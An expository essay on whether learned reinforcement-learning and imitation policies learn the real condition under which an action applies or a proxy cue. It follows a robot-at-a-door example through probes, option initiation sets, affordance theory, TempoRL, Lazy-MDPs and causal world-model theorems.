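# Do learned policies know when to act, and does that knowledge survive a change of conditions?

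## What it means for a policy to know when to act

In machine learning, a policy is the learned rule that maps an agent's observations, together with its goal or instruction if it has one, to actions. Game-playing programs, robot arms and language models that operate a computer can all run on policies learned through training rather than programmed case by case. In the limited set of situations that training covers, some actions are right because they are both *feasible* and *called for*. An action is feasible if it can succeed in the present state, and called for if the goal or instruction requires it now. Its *applicability condition* is the set of circumstances in which the action is both.

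A policy can do well in training even if its behaviour does not depend on the applicability condition. Some other feature of the scene may have always accompanied the condition, and the policy may have come to depend on that feature instead. As long as the two occur together, the policy's behaviour does not reveal which one it depends on. When one occurs without the other, the policy acts when it should not, possibly as skilfully as before, or fails to act when it should.

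### A robot at a door

For example, a robot in an office corridor should open a door only when the door is unlocked and someone has asked. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here means whether the door is locked, whether someone has asked, and where the robot's arm is. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as pulling the handle or waiting. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. In this example, the robot gains 1 for opening the door on request, loses 1 for opening it when nobody asked, loses 0.1 for pulling at a locked door, and gets 0 for waiting.

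Researchers usually write such a problem down as a Markov decision process. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, give the standard definition: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, the dynamics $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. (Some agents also learn an approximation of $P$, called a world model.) A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, and its value from a starting state $s$ is the discounted reward it can expect to collect. If $R_0$, $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on are the rewards of the successive steps from $s$ onwards, that value is the average, over everything that chance may bring, of a weighted sum:

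$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Under this definition, the policy's input is the whole state, but a real robot gets only a camera image and some sound. The bolt may be inside the door frame, where no camera can see it.

There are two common ways to train the robot. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions and collects rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In *imitation learning*, a person operates the robot, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until it reproduces what the person did on the same observations. Imitation has the large practical advantage of needing no reward function, but the recordings don't directly show why the person acted. For example, the recorded action is the same whether the person waits because the door is locked or because nobody has asked.

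To handle the door correctly, the robot must be able to reach for the handle, grip it, turn it and pull without slipping. It must also judge whether opening the door is feasible, which depends on the bolt, and whether it is called for, which depends on the request. A robot can fail at one of these and succeed at the others. It may grip well but pull on locked doors, or it may know when to act but lose its grip on the handle.

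Khetarpal and colleagues use a coffee machine to illustrate the difference between an action being feasible and being called for. The machine makes it possible to get coffee (an *affordance*, in their terms), but making coffee may be a bad idea if the agent must sleep soon or has an upset stomach. Some robot systems build this distinction into their code. In *PDSketch*, a language for describing what a robot's actions do, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) give every action a precondition, an effect and a separate "primitive policy" that produces the motor commands. For the door, the precondition would be "unlocked", the primitive policy would produce the pull, and the request would be a goal that a planner tries to reach. The robot can learn the primitive policy from demonstrations or by reinforcement learning before it learns anything about the action's wider effects on the world.

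Most policies trained end to end do not separate deciding when to act from carrying out the action. One network maps pixels and an instruction to a movement, and a single reward number combines the penalties for a slipped grip and a bad decision. If such a network has learned when to open a door, that knowledge is somewhere in its weights, with nothing to identify which ones.

### Two policies that agree throughout training

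Whether a policy knows when to act depends on which condition its actions follow. Showing that a robot is "only responding to cues" doesn't answer this question, because every policy maps observations to actions. Even a robot that opens the door exactly when it should is responding to cues.

Suppose a green lamp in the training building is wired to the lock so that it is lit exactly when the bolt is drawn. The lamp is a *proxy cue*, a feature that accompanied the applicability condition in training but is not the condition itself. When someone has asked, one policy opens the door if the bolt is drawn, and another opens it if the lamp is lit. Both policies then move to a building where the green lamp shows only that the power is on, so it is always lit.

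| Door | Has someone asked? | Policy that follows the bolt, either building | Policy that follows the lamp, training building | Policy that follows the lamp, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Yes | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Unlocked | No | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Locked | Yes | Waits | Waits | Pulls at the locked door |
| Locked | No | Waits | Waits | Waits |

In the training building, the two policies agree in all four door states, so no amount of further practice there could tell them apart. In the new building, they still agree in three of the four.

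The training data don't determine a single policy. Lock, request and lamp each take two values, which makes eight combinations. A policy picks either "pull" or "wait" for each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible policies. In the training building, lamp and bolt always match, so only four combinations ever occur. Fixing the right action in those four leaves the other four free, so $2^4 = 16$ policies behave perfectly in training and earn the same reward. Only one of them follows the real condition in all eight combinations, and the training reward doesn't distinguish it from the other fifteen. Which of the sixteen training produces depends on the learning algorithm and the network, which may pick up some features more easily than others. A bright green lamp is probably easier to pick up from pixels than the edge of a bolt.

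Demonstrations can be even more ambiguous about when to act. If the person recorded only successful openings, the data cover only the table's top row, and a policy that always pulls the handle fits them perfectly. A policy can also learn to respond to a proxy for the request. If everyone who came near the door in training wanted it open, a policy that opens it whenever someone stands close does as well in training as one that waits for a request, but it will also open the door for someone who has stopped there to read a phone.

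When the bolt is out of sight, a policy has to rely on some sign of its position, and some signs are more reliably connected to the lock than others. The lamp's connection to the lock depends on an electrician's choice, while resistance in the handle comes from the bolt itself. A robot that tries the handle gently before pulling therefore has a check that carries over to most buildings.

Average scores can hide all this. If the four door states are equally common and the robot makes one decision per visit, the policy that follows the lamp averages 0.25 in training and 0.225 in the new building. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the gap between training and testing performance as a measure of generalisation, and here that gap is 0.025, a tenth of the training score. Yet the policy is wrong every time someone asks for a locked door. If the penalty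 for pulling at a locked door were 10 instead of 0.1, the same mistake would lower the average to −2.25. The gap is a poor measure of how much of the condition the policy has learned, because it also depends on how often the case that exposes the mistake comes up and how large the penalty is.

### What can change between training and use

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent sees in training and those it meets afterwards. Researchers usually model this with a contextual Markov decision process, a family of related problems in which a variable called the context determines which problem the agent faces. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a context that is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. For the robot, the context could be the building. The agent trains on one set of contexts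 and then faces another set "zero-shot", with no time to adapt.

A test is not hard just because its contexts are new. In *Explore-Go* (2024), training and test tasks are drawn separately from the same distribution. This is a sensible way to check whether a policy has memorised its training tasks, but a weak way to check whether it relies on a proxy cue, because a cue that holds across the whole distribution also holds in the test tasks. If one manufacturer supplied every door and wired every lamp to the lock, testing in a hundred unseen buildings would not reveal that a policy was following the lamp. To detect this, testers would have to break the link between lamp and lock deliberately or find a building where it is already broken.

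*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an environment by its states, actions, dynamics, reward function and distribution of starting states. The four kinds of shift that matter most for knowing when to act correspond roughly to changes in these parts.

*Changed appearance* alters what the robot sees but not how the door works or what the request means. For example, someone repaints the door, moves the camera, or installs a lamp that is always lit. The applicability condition has not changed, so a policy that has learned it should behave as before if it can still make out the relevant features. The always-lit lamp is a borderline case, because it can be described either as a new appearance for locked doors or as a combination of lamp and lock that never occurred in training.

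*Changed dynamics* alter what actions do. The new door has a stronger spring, or opens only if the robot pushes. This can change which actions are feasible, and it makes mistakes harder to interpret. If the stiff door looks just like the old one, no policy could get the first pull right except by luck, so a failure doesn't show what the robot had learned. A fair test gives the robot some evidence of the change, though the robot may not benefit from it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier experiments in which agents with direct access to the context did not always do better than agents trained across many contexts without it.

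*A changed goal or instruction* changes what the policy should do but not the building. Suppose "open the door when someone asks" becomes "keep it shut until five o'clock". Pulling still opens the door only if it is unlocked. But a policy that has learned only to pull whenever someone speaks will open the door in response to the order to keep it shut.

In the remaining kind, the robot reaches a *familiar environment by an unfamiliar route*. For example, it approaches the same door from a different corridor, or stands at the handle after a failed pull that no demonstrator made. *Explore-Go* studies tasks that differ only in their starting state, and distinguishes reachable from unreachable generalisation, roughly by whether the agent could have got to the new situation from its training starts. If it could have, the dynamics and the goal are the same as in training, and the agent lacks only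 experience of that situation. Imitation learning is prone to this problem because small errors carry the robot into positions that a competent demonstrator never occupied, and errors made there carry it further off.

### The same division in human skill

Researchers also disagree about whether, in people, knowing when to act is a separate piece of knowledge or simply part of being good at something. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) argue that skill combines motor acuity, the smoother and less variable movement that comes with practice, with factual knowledge. That knowledge includes what to do to start an action, which differs for a sailor in a storm and a sailor in a calm. They hold that knowing how to swing a racket is the same kind of state as knowing when to swing it. They reject the view that skill is independent of knowing facts. The philosopher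 Hubert Dreyfus, who held this view, compared rules to training wheels that experts leave behind. The neuroscientific support for it came largely from H.M., a patient with severe amnesia after brain surgery, who got better at tracing a star in a mirror over three days while remembering none of the sessions. Stanley and Krakauer answer that he received verbal instructions every time. In a later study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, amnesic patients improved at using unfamiliar tools only when someone explained the tools again each day. On this reading, practice refined the patients' movements, but they still needed someone else to supply the knowledge of what to do.

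Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, reply that this proves too little. Instructions that a patient holds in working memory for a few minutes may be too short-lived to count as knowledge, and at most the data show that people with amnesia can use such instructions to get started. Patients who show skill without a large store of facts in long-term memory are also evidence against the claim that skill in general requires one. That objection seems right about H.M., but it depends on counting mirror drawing as a skill, which Stanley and Krakauer deny. De Brigard, in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems*, disputes the evidence that memory for facts and memory for skills are separate systems, but does not side with Stanley and Krakauer either. Fridland (2017), in *Skill and motor control*, argues that motor control is itself intelligent,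 not the brute low-level process that Stanley and Krakauer describe. So the human evidence does not establish two neatly separate stores. Selecting an action is still different from executing it precisely, since a drop shot can be the right choice and still hit the net. Krakauer himself uses this distinction in an interview with Kim (2021), in *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill*, and it holds however the brain produces the two.

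### Three tests and what each can miss

Stanley and Krakauer do not require that a person be able to put knowledge into words. They cite with approval the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who describes knowing facts as having information and being able to use it to guide action. A robot that cannot speak could meet that description in a thin sense. To find out whether its policy does, one could check what the policy does, what information it carries, and whether that information affects what it does.

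The most direct check is to change the conditions and observe what the policy does. An experimenter lights the lamp over a locked door and darkens it over an unlocked one, keeping everything else the same. A policy that responds to the bolt rather than the lamp gets both right. But a policy may also pass by using another proxy cue the experimenter overlooked, such as the hum of the lock's motor, and camera images allow too many combinations to test them all, as one could with three yes-or-no features. A failure is ambiguous too, since the changed lighting may have spoiled the camera image or the hand may have slipped. Waiting is the easiest result to misread. A robot that freezes in any strange scene will leave a locked door alone whether or not it recognises the lock, so each case in which it should wait needs an equally strange partner in which it should act.

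A *linear probe* looks for the information inside the network. It is a simple classifier trained to read a fact off a network's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from observation to action. The experimenter collects activation vectors $h$ from many moments, marks each moment "locked" or "unlocked", and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{unlocked}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

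comes out high for unlocked doors and low for locked ones. If the probe also gets new moments right, the activations carry information about the lock in an easily readable form.

The probe, like the policy, may rely on the lamp if it is fitted only on data from the training building. The experimenter would then mistake a lamp detector for a lock detector. The remedy is again to test it where the lamp does not match the state of the bolt. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that no single weighted sum can extract. Even a successful probe does not show that the information influences the arm. A camera image contains much that is irrelevant to the task, and some of it will survive several layers into the network without affecting the action.

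To find out about influence, the experimenter alters the information and sees whether the action changes. The robot faces a locked door, someone has asked, and the probe reads "locked". The experimenter then replaces the activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{2\,(w\cdot h+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

which flips the sign of $w\cdot h+b$ and leaves every direction at right angles to $w$ untouched. The probe now reads "unlocked" with the same confidence as before. If the robot reaches out and pulls, the altered information probably helps to drive the decision. If it goes on waiting, the policy may ignore that information, or the network may hold a second copy elsewhere that the experimenter missed.

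An altered vector may also be one that no real scene would produce, and the network can then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to locks. A clean pull at the handle is therefore much better evidence than a flailing arm, and a change of equal size in a random direction should not produce the same pull. Even a clean result holds only for the conditions of the experiment. The direction $w$ may track the bolt in one building but the lamp in both, and only a trial with the lamp lit over a locked door will show whether it follows the lamp or the bolt.

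## Systems built to learn when an action applies

Some researchers avoid having to search a network for the applicability condition by giving the condition a component of its own, which they can train and test separately from the movement. Much of this work builds on the *options framework*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. An option is a skill that can last for many steps, such as opening a door. It consists of:

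- an *initiation set* $I$, the states from which the agent may start the skill
- a policy $\pi$, which chooses the actions while the skill is running
- a *termination condition* $\beta(s)$, the probability that the skill stops when the agent reaches state $s$.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a set of McGill University lecture slides, gives the example of a robot that may go forward if no obstacle is in front of it and stops when it gets too close to another object. For the door, $I$ could contain the states in which the bolt is drawn back and the handle is within reach, and $\beta$ would become 1 once the door is open.

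An initiation set specifies only the states in which an option can start. A higher-level policy chooses which of the options available in the current state to run.

Initiation sets are useful because an agent with hundreds of skills can use only a few of them at any moment, and ruling out the rest makes planning and learning easier. However, Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues point out in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for discovering options assume that every option applies everywhere.

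### Preconditions and conditional effects

Initiation sets closely resemble the *preconditions* of classical planning. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, a programmer writes down what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A planner then looks for a sequence in which the earlier actions make the later ones possible.

A *conditional effect* happens only if its own condition is true. If that condition is false, the action goes ahead without that effect, whereas a false precondition prevents the planner from using the action at all. In Mao and colleagues' PDSketch, moving an object into a container always changes the object's position but changes its wetness only if the container is of a certain type. For the office robot, "the alarm sounds if someone has armed it" would be a conditional effect of opening the door, so the robot could know exactly when it can open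 doors and still set off the alarm.

Mao and colleagues use a neural network to learn the condition under which such an effect occurs. The network outputs a number $c$ between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the new wetness as $cw' + (1-c)w$, where $w$ is the old wetness and $w'$ is the wetness if the effect occurs in full. Because $c$ can vary smoothly, training can adjust it gradually.

The same fact can often be expressed either as a precondition of an action or as a condition on its effect. For example, "pull the handle" could have no precondition but open the door only if it is unbolted. Reinforcement-learning environments usually work this way. The agent may try any action in any state, and an infeasible action does nothing, so the agent has to work out the preconditions from its failures.

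Zhu, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations*, gave an agent this problem at an early date. They wrote STRIPS rules for ten simulated kitchens, for example that a fridge must be open before food can go in, and hid the rules from the agent, which received only camera images and a record of what it was holding. Each kitchen offered about 80 actions on average. The network learned features $\phi(s,a)$ of each state and action, and *successor features* $\psi(s,a)$, which add up the discounted features the agent can expect from then on. One weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ turns the first into the immediate reward and the second into the long-run value:

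$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf{w}, \qquad Q(s,a)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

This separates the task description, $\mathbf{w}$, from the description of what follows from what, so the latter is easier to reuse for a new task. Reinforcement learning from scratch was intractable with so many actions, so the agent first imitated a planner that did have the rules.

The model separated successful from failed actions with an area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) of 0.91. This means a randomly chosen successful action had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failed one, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result, but an agent deciding whether to reach into the fridge needs a cut-off score above which it acts, and the AUC doesn't give the error rate at that cut-off.

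### Affordances and the cost of leaving actions out

All this assumes a definition of success. Khetarpal and colleagues supply one through what they call an *intent*. The intent $I_a$ of an action $a$ assigns to each state the distribution of next states that the action should bring about. The action satisfies its intent in state $s$ to degree $\epsilon$ if

$$d\big(I_a(s),\,P(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\big)\le\epsilon$$

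Here $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose pulling is meant to open a door that sticks half the time. The distance is then $\tfrac12(|1-0.5|+|0-0.5|)=0.5$. The affordances are the state-action pairs whose distance is at most the tolerance $\epsilon$, so pulling the sticky door counts as one only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5.

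Khetarpal and colleagues prove that planning as if every action achieved its intent exactly yields a policy whose value is at most $2\epsilon\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ below that of the best policy, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, it is an informative 1.8 for $\epsilon=0.01$, but for $\epsilon=0.1$ it is 18, which is uninformative because no policy can collect more than 10 in total.

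Their main theorem covers an agent that estimates the dynamics from data, but only for the affordances, and treats all other actions as impossible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the amount of data, $|\mathcal{AF}|$ the number of affordances and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal given those affordances. A smaller set of affordances leaves fewer quantities to estimate and fewer policies to mistake for the best one. More data shrinks the square root, so an agent with plenty of data can afford a larger set.

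Experiments on a 19-by-19 grid were consistent with this. With only 25 to 200 recorded trajectories, plans were best when the set of allowed actions was of intermediate size, and larger sets did better as the data grew. Restricting the set also made planning much faster on grids more than 15 squares wide. But a strict tolerance also excludes useful actions. A robot that rules out pulling the sticky door because it works only half the time will never leave the room if that door is the only way out.

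Khetarpal and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict affordances. A simulated agent made random moves in a box with a dividing wall, and they labelled each move for four intents (left, right, up, down) according to whether the agent had moved that way. The classifier selected the moves that a separate model of the dynamics had to predict. They tested this model and an ordinary one on moves longer than any in training. When the move was away from the wall, only one of five ordinary models predicted the result well, while all five models with the classifier made reasonable predictions. When the move was into the wall, the ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through it, whereas the classifier ruled the move out. The two kinds of model had reached similar training losses, so comparing those losses would not have revealed the difference.

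This is evidence that learned conditions can still hold after a small change. The wall and the box stayed the same, and the researchers chose the four intents in advance.

### Learning an initiation set while the skill is still changing

For a skill that no longer changes, learning the initiation set is straightforward:

1. Start the skill from some state and let it run until it reaches its subgoal or runs out of time.
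2. Label every state along the way 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the state.
4. Admit to the initiation set every state whose predicted probability of success is above a threshold $T$.

An initiation set learned in this way depends on the agent as well as the door. A robot with a weak grip has a smaller initiation set than one with a strong grip, even in front of the same handle. If the robot is still learning to grip, its labels can become outdated. Bagaria and colleagues describe how a state from which the early policy failed keeps its 0 after the policy has improved. The set also tends to shrink, because the agent stops starting the skill from excluded states and so never finds out that it could now succeed there. The labels are also crude, because if the robot reaches the handle, grips it and slips at the last moment, all the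 good steps before the slip get a 0 too.

Their remedy is an *initiation value function* $V(s)$, an estimate of the probability that the present policy will succeed from $s$. The agent learns it by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the state that came next. A run that ends in a slip can then still raise the estimate for its early steps, if other runs have shown that a hand on the handle usually leads to an open door. The agent can use $V$ directly as the classifier or use it to reweight the old labels. An example with label $Y$ (1 or 0) gets the weight

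$$w(s)=Y\,V(s)+(1-Y)\,(1-V(s))$$

A recorded failure has a weight of 0.9 when $V(s)$ is 0.1, but only 0.2 once the policy improves and $V(s)$ rises to 0.8. To stop the set from shrinking, the agent adds a bonus to $V(s)$ in states where the estimate has recently changed or where the agent has rarely tried the skill.

Bagaria and colleagues first tested this on a small grid of four rooms and on the first screen of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They reset the game to many states, recorded whether the classifier admitted each one, and then ran the skill anyway to see whether it succeeded. They measured both the classifier's accuracy and the size of the region where the skill works, because accuracy alone can mislead. If the classifier rejects every state, the skill gets no practice and keeps failing, so the rejections stay correct. The usual classifier did worse than the new methods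 on both measures, and its accuracy fell during training even though the skills were improving.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to choose a starting grasp from 250 candidates and learn to use it. Most grasps worked for opening a door, so choosing at random did about as well as any other method. Good grasps were rarer for a lever and a sliding mechanism, and there only the reweighted classifier consistently produced success rates above 50 per cent. In the last test, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze by learning a chain of skills, each ending where the next could begin. It solved the maze reliably with the new methods but never with the usual classifier. An earlier version of the same system had solved this maze with the usual classifier, but its designers had based the initiation sets only on the robot's position, ignoring the rest of its 30-number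 state. They had therefore decided in advance which features mattered, whereas a system that has to know when to act must usually learn this itself.

A classifier trained on better labels can still rely on a proxy cue such as the green lamp. Bagaria and colleagues tested their initiation sets in the environments where the agents had trained, so their results do not show which features the classifiers relied on. The method also needs a clear point of success, which a skill such as running as fast as possible lacks.

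### Actions that change nothing

*Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ardon, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler label, calling an action inapplicable in a state if it leaves that state unchanged. The agent can check this after a single step, without waiting to see whether it reaches a goal. While the policy learns from reward, a second network learns from these checks to predict whether each action will change the state, and the system blocks the actions that it predicts will not. The system ignores the predictions part of the time, in case they are wrong.

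How many state-action pairs an agent could skip depends on how restrictive the environment is. Perfect knowledge of the inapplicable actions ruled out 74 per cent of state-action pairs in a task with a key and a door, and 36 per cent in a plainer grid. In a maze, agents that learned during training which actions were inapplicable performed well sooner than agents trained on reward alone with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

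Because the second network never receives the reward, what it learns does not depend on the goal. A network trained in the maze sped up learning in the key-and-door task, and vice versa. Reusing the old policy worked badly because it was still biased towards its old task. The system kept training both networks in the new task, so these results show faster learning but not how an agent would behave without further training. Ardon and colleagues add that transfer requires the two environments to share actions and the features that make an action inapplicable. Walls block movement in both the maze and the key-and-door task, but an agent learns nothing about keys from its experience of walls. They tested only deterministic environments that the agent could observe in full, so their tests don't cover the bolt hidden in the door frame.

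Their definition treats an action that changes nothing as inapplicable. Waiting in front of a locked door changes nothing, so the system would block it even though it is the only right action there. The problem did not arise in their grids because waiting was not among the actions, but a robot that should sometimes wait would need an exception.

### Learning when to decide

The methods so far concern what is possible in a given state. Others concern timing. Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *TempoRL*, train an agent to choose both an action and the number of steps for which to repeat it. The agent keeps two tables or networks of estimated values, one for actions, $Q(s,a)$, and one for repeat lengths, $Q_J(s,j\,|\,a)$. One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

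1. In state $s$, choose the action $a$ with the highest $Q(s,a)$, or occasionally a random one for the sake of exploration.
2. Given $s$ and $a$, choose a repeat length $j$ between 1 and a maximum $J$ in the same way, using $Q_J$.
3. Carry out $a$ for $j$ steps and record every state and reward on the way.
4. For each single step, move $Q$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.
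5. For each stretch of $k$ steps within the repetition, move $Q_J$ towards the rewards collected over the stretch plus the value of the best action at its end:

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k-1}+\gamma^{k}\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+k},a')$$

6. Return to the first step from the new state.

A repetition of length $j$ contains $j(j+1)/2$ such stretches, so three steps yield six examples. On a small grid with a cliff, agents trained this way averaged about 5 decisions per episode, against 28 for ordinary Q-learning, and reached half the maximum reward 13.6 times faster. In the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, an ordinary agent walked forward almost constantly and made about 25 crossings. The TempoRL agent learned when to dodge and came close to the maximum of 34. In tasks that need frequent decisions, such as landing a spacecraft, it learned to decide at nearly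 every step. It was slightly slower than an ordinary agent at balancing a pendulum, where repeating an action easily overshoots.

Knowing when to reconsider is useful, but it is only part of knowing when to act. As Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, object, a TempoRL agent is always carrying out some action it has chosen and never leaves matters alone. They add a "lazy" action that hands control to a fixed default policy, and charge the agent a penalty $\eta$ for every step on which it acts for itself. They prove that the best policy takes control only where the *lazy-gap* is larger than $\eta$:

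$$G(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

This is the value of the best action minus the average value of the actions the default policy $\bar\pi$ would take. On Atari games with a random default policy, agents scored close to DQN, a standard method, and sometimes higher, while taking control in only a limited set of states.

How well this matches the applicability condition depends on the default. For the robot at the door, with the rewards given earlier and one decision per visit, suppose the default is to wait. The lazy-gap is then 1 when the door is unlocked and someone has asked, and 0 in the other three cases, so with a penalty of 0.1 the robot takes control exactly when it should open the door. If the default is instead to pull at random half the time, the gap is 0.5 at an unlocked door, whether or not anyone has asked, and 0.05 at a locked one. With the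 same penalty, the robot takes control at every unlocked door and leaves the locked ones to the random policy. "Lazy" here means leaving the decision to the default, which is different from being trained to hold still.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Each of these systems had a training signal for some part of the condition under which an action applies: whether a run reached its subgoal, whether the state changed, whether a movement did what was intended, or the penalty for taking control. Networks trained this way can learn where actions work or where intervening is worthwhile, and some of that knowledge remains useful when the goal changes. Most policies are trained only on reward or demonstrations, which many different policies may fit equally well, so these results are not evidence that most policies also learn when an action applies.

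In Ardon and colleagues' maze, it is hard to tell whether the agents trained on reward alone learned where the walls are. They also made fewer useless moves as training went on, though the number fell more slowly. But an agent that has memorised a good route to one square stops bumping into walls as well. Such policies did poorly when reused for a new goal, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a policy could have learned exactly where it can move and still head for the old square.

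## What mathematical proofs say a generalising policy must contain

One can assume that a policy performs well under changed conditions and prove what information it must contain, rather than train a policy and search it for the applicability condition. Such a proof holds for every kind of network and training method because it depends only on performance.

The best-known early attempt is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby showed that under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. They then interpreted that policy as a model. But the policy could be to take the same action in every state, so a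 robot that only waits could count as a model of its building. The result is much weaker than the claim people often take the theorem to prove, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

Google DeepMind has recently proved two stronger theorems, one about agents that cope with changes to their environment and the other about agents that cope with new goals.

### Interventions and causal models

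*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats a change to the environment as an *intervention*, which alters one part of the process that produces a situation and leaves the rest unchanged. Examples are sliding the bolt, smashing the lamp, and rewiring the lamp so that it is always lit. The last is written $\text{do}(\text{lamp}=\text{lit})$.

Forcing the lamp to be lit is different from finding it lit. Suppose half the doors in the training building are unlocked, and the lamp is lit exactly when the bolt is drawn. A robot that sees a lit lamp there can be certain that the door is unlocked. If an electrician forces every lamp to be lit, only half the doors under lit lamps are unlocked:

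$$P(\text{unlocked}\mid\text{lamp}=\text{lit})=1,\qquad P(\text{unlocked}\mid\text{do}(\text{lamp}=\text{lit}))=0.5$$

A *causal model* contains enough information to calculate both numbers. It consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole situation, which for the door is $P(\text{bolt})\,P(\text{lamp}\mid\text{bolt})$. Predicting the result of an intervention means removing the factor for the forced variable and keeping the rest. Forcing the lamp removes $P(\text{lamp}\mid\text{bolt})$ and leaves $P(\text{bolt})$ unchanged.

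Cause and effect could also be reversed. In a building with electric locks, the lamp's circuit might power the lock, so that switching on the lamp pulls back the bolt. The lamp and bolt would match there too, so watching them could not distinguish the two buildings, which behave differently only when someone interferes with the lamp.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility (a reward for that decision). Its regret $\delta$ is the gap between the best achievable average utility and its own. They prove that if the agent has zero regret under every intervention in a large set, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is small, the policies determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret and whose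 graph may be missing weak causal links. Conversely, anyone who has an accurate causal model can calculate a good policy for each intervention.

The variables include proxies such as the lamp, which has no effect on whether pulling succeeds but influences the utility through the robot's decision if the robot looks at it. A robot that copes with every intervention must therefore contain the information that the lamp depends on the bolt and not the other way round. The robot in the earlier example, which pulled at locked doors under an always-lit lamp, lacked this information.

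### Mixing interventions until the best decision flips

The proof relies on finding the exact point at which the agent's best decision changes. This makes it possible to reconstruct a causal model even though the agent only ever pulls or waits. The door example gives a simple version of the argument.

Suppose someone has asked for the door, and a cover over the camera hides both lamp and bolt. Let $p$ be the probability that the door is unlocked. With the rewards from the earlier example, waiting earns 0 and pulling earns on average

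$$p-0.1\,(1-p)=1.1p-0.1$$

Pulling is better only if $p$ is above 1/11. An experimenter who knows the rewards but not $p$ can work out $p$ from the robot's decisions. She tells the robot about a mixed intervention: with probability $q$ she will leave the door as it is, and otherwise she will bolt it. The door is then unlocked with probability $qp$, so the robot should pull only if $qp$ is above 1/11. She raises $q$ from 0 until the robot switches from waiting to pulling. If it switches at $q^*$, then $p=1/(11q^*)$. A switch at about 0.18 means about half the doors are unlocked.

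She changes the mixture to find the direction of the arrow. With probability $q$, she switches on the lamp instead of leaving the building alone. If the lamp only indicates the position of the bolt, switching it on doesn't affect the lock, and the decision still flips at $q = 0.18$. If the lamp's circuit powers the lock, switching on the lamp always unlocks the door, and the decision flips at $q = 1/11$, about 0.09.

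In the general proof, Richens and Everitt also search for the mixtures at which the best decision changes, then calculate the graph and the probabilities from them. They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, to measure how its errors depend on the agent's regret.

### What the agent is given

Some of the theorem's conditions only exclude cases where there is nothing to learn. If pulling at a locked door carried no penalty, a robot that pulled at every request would be optimal in every building, even if it had learned nothing about locks. Richens and Everitt therefore require that the best policy depend on the environment. They also exclude rare, finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the utility's variance but not its average.

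A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment on which its utility depends. A single visit to the door meets this condition because pulling the handle doesn't move the bolt, but the condition fails if a pull might jam the lock for the robot's next visit. It also fails in most control and reinforcement-learning tasks. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs, but they don't prove that it does.

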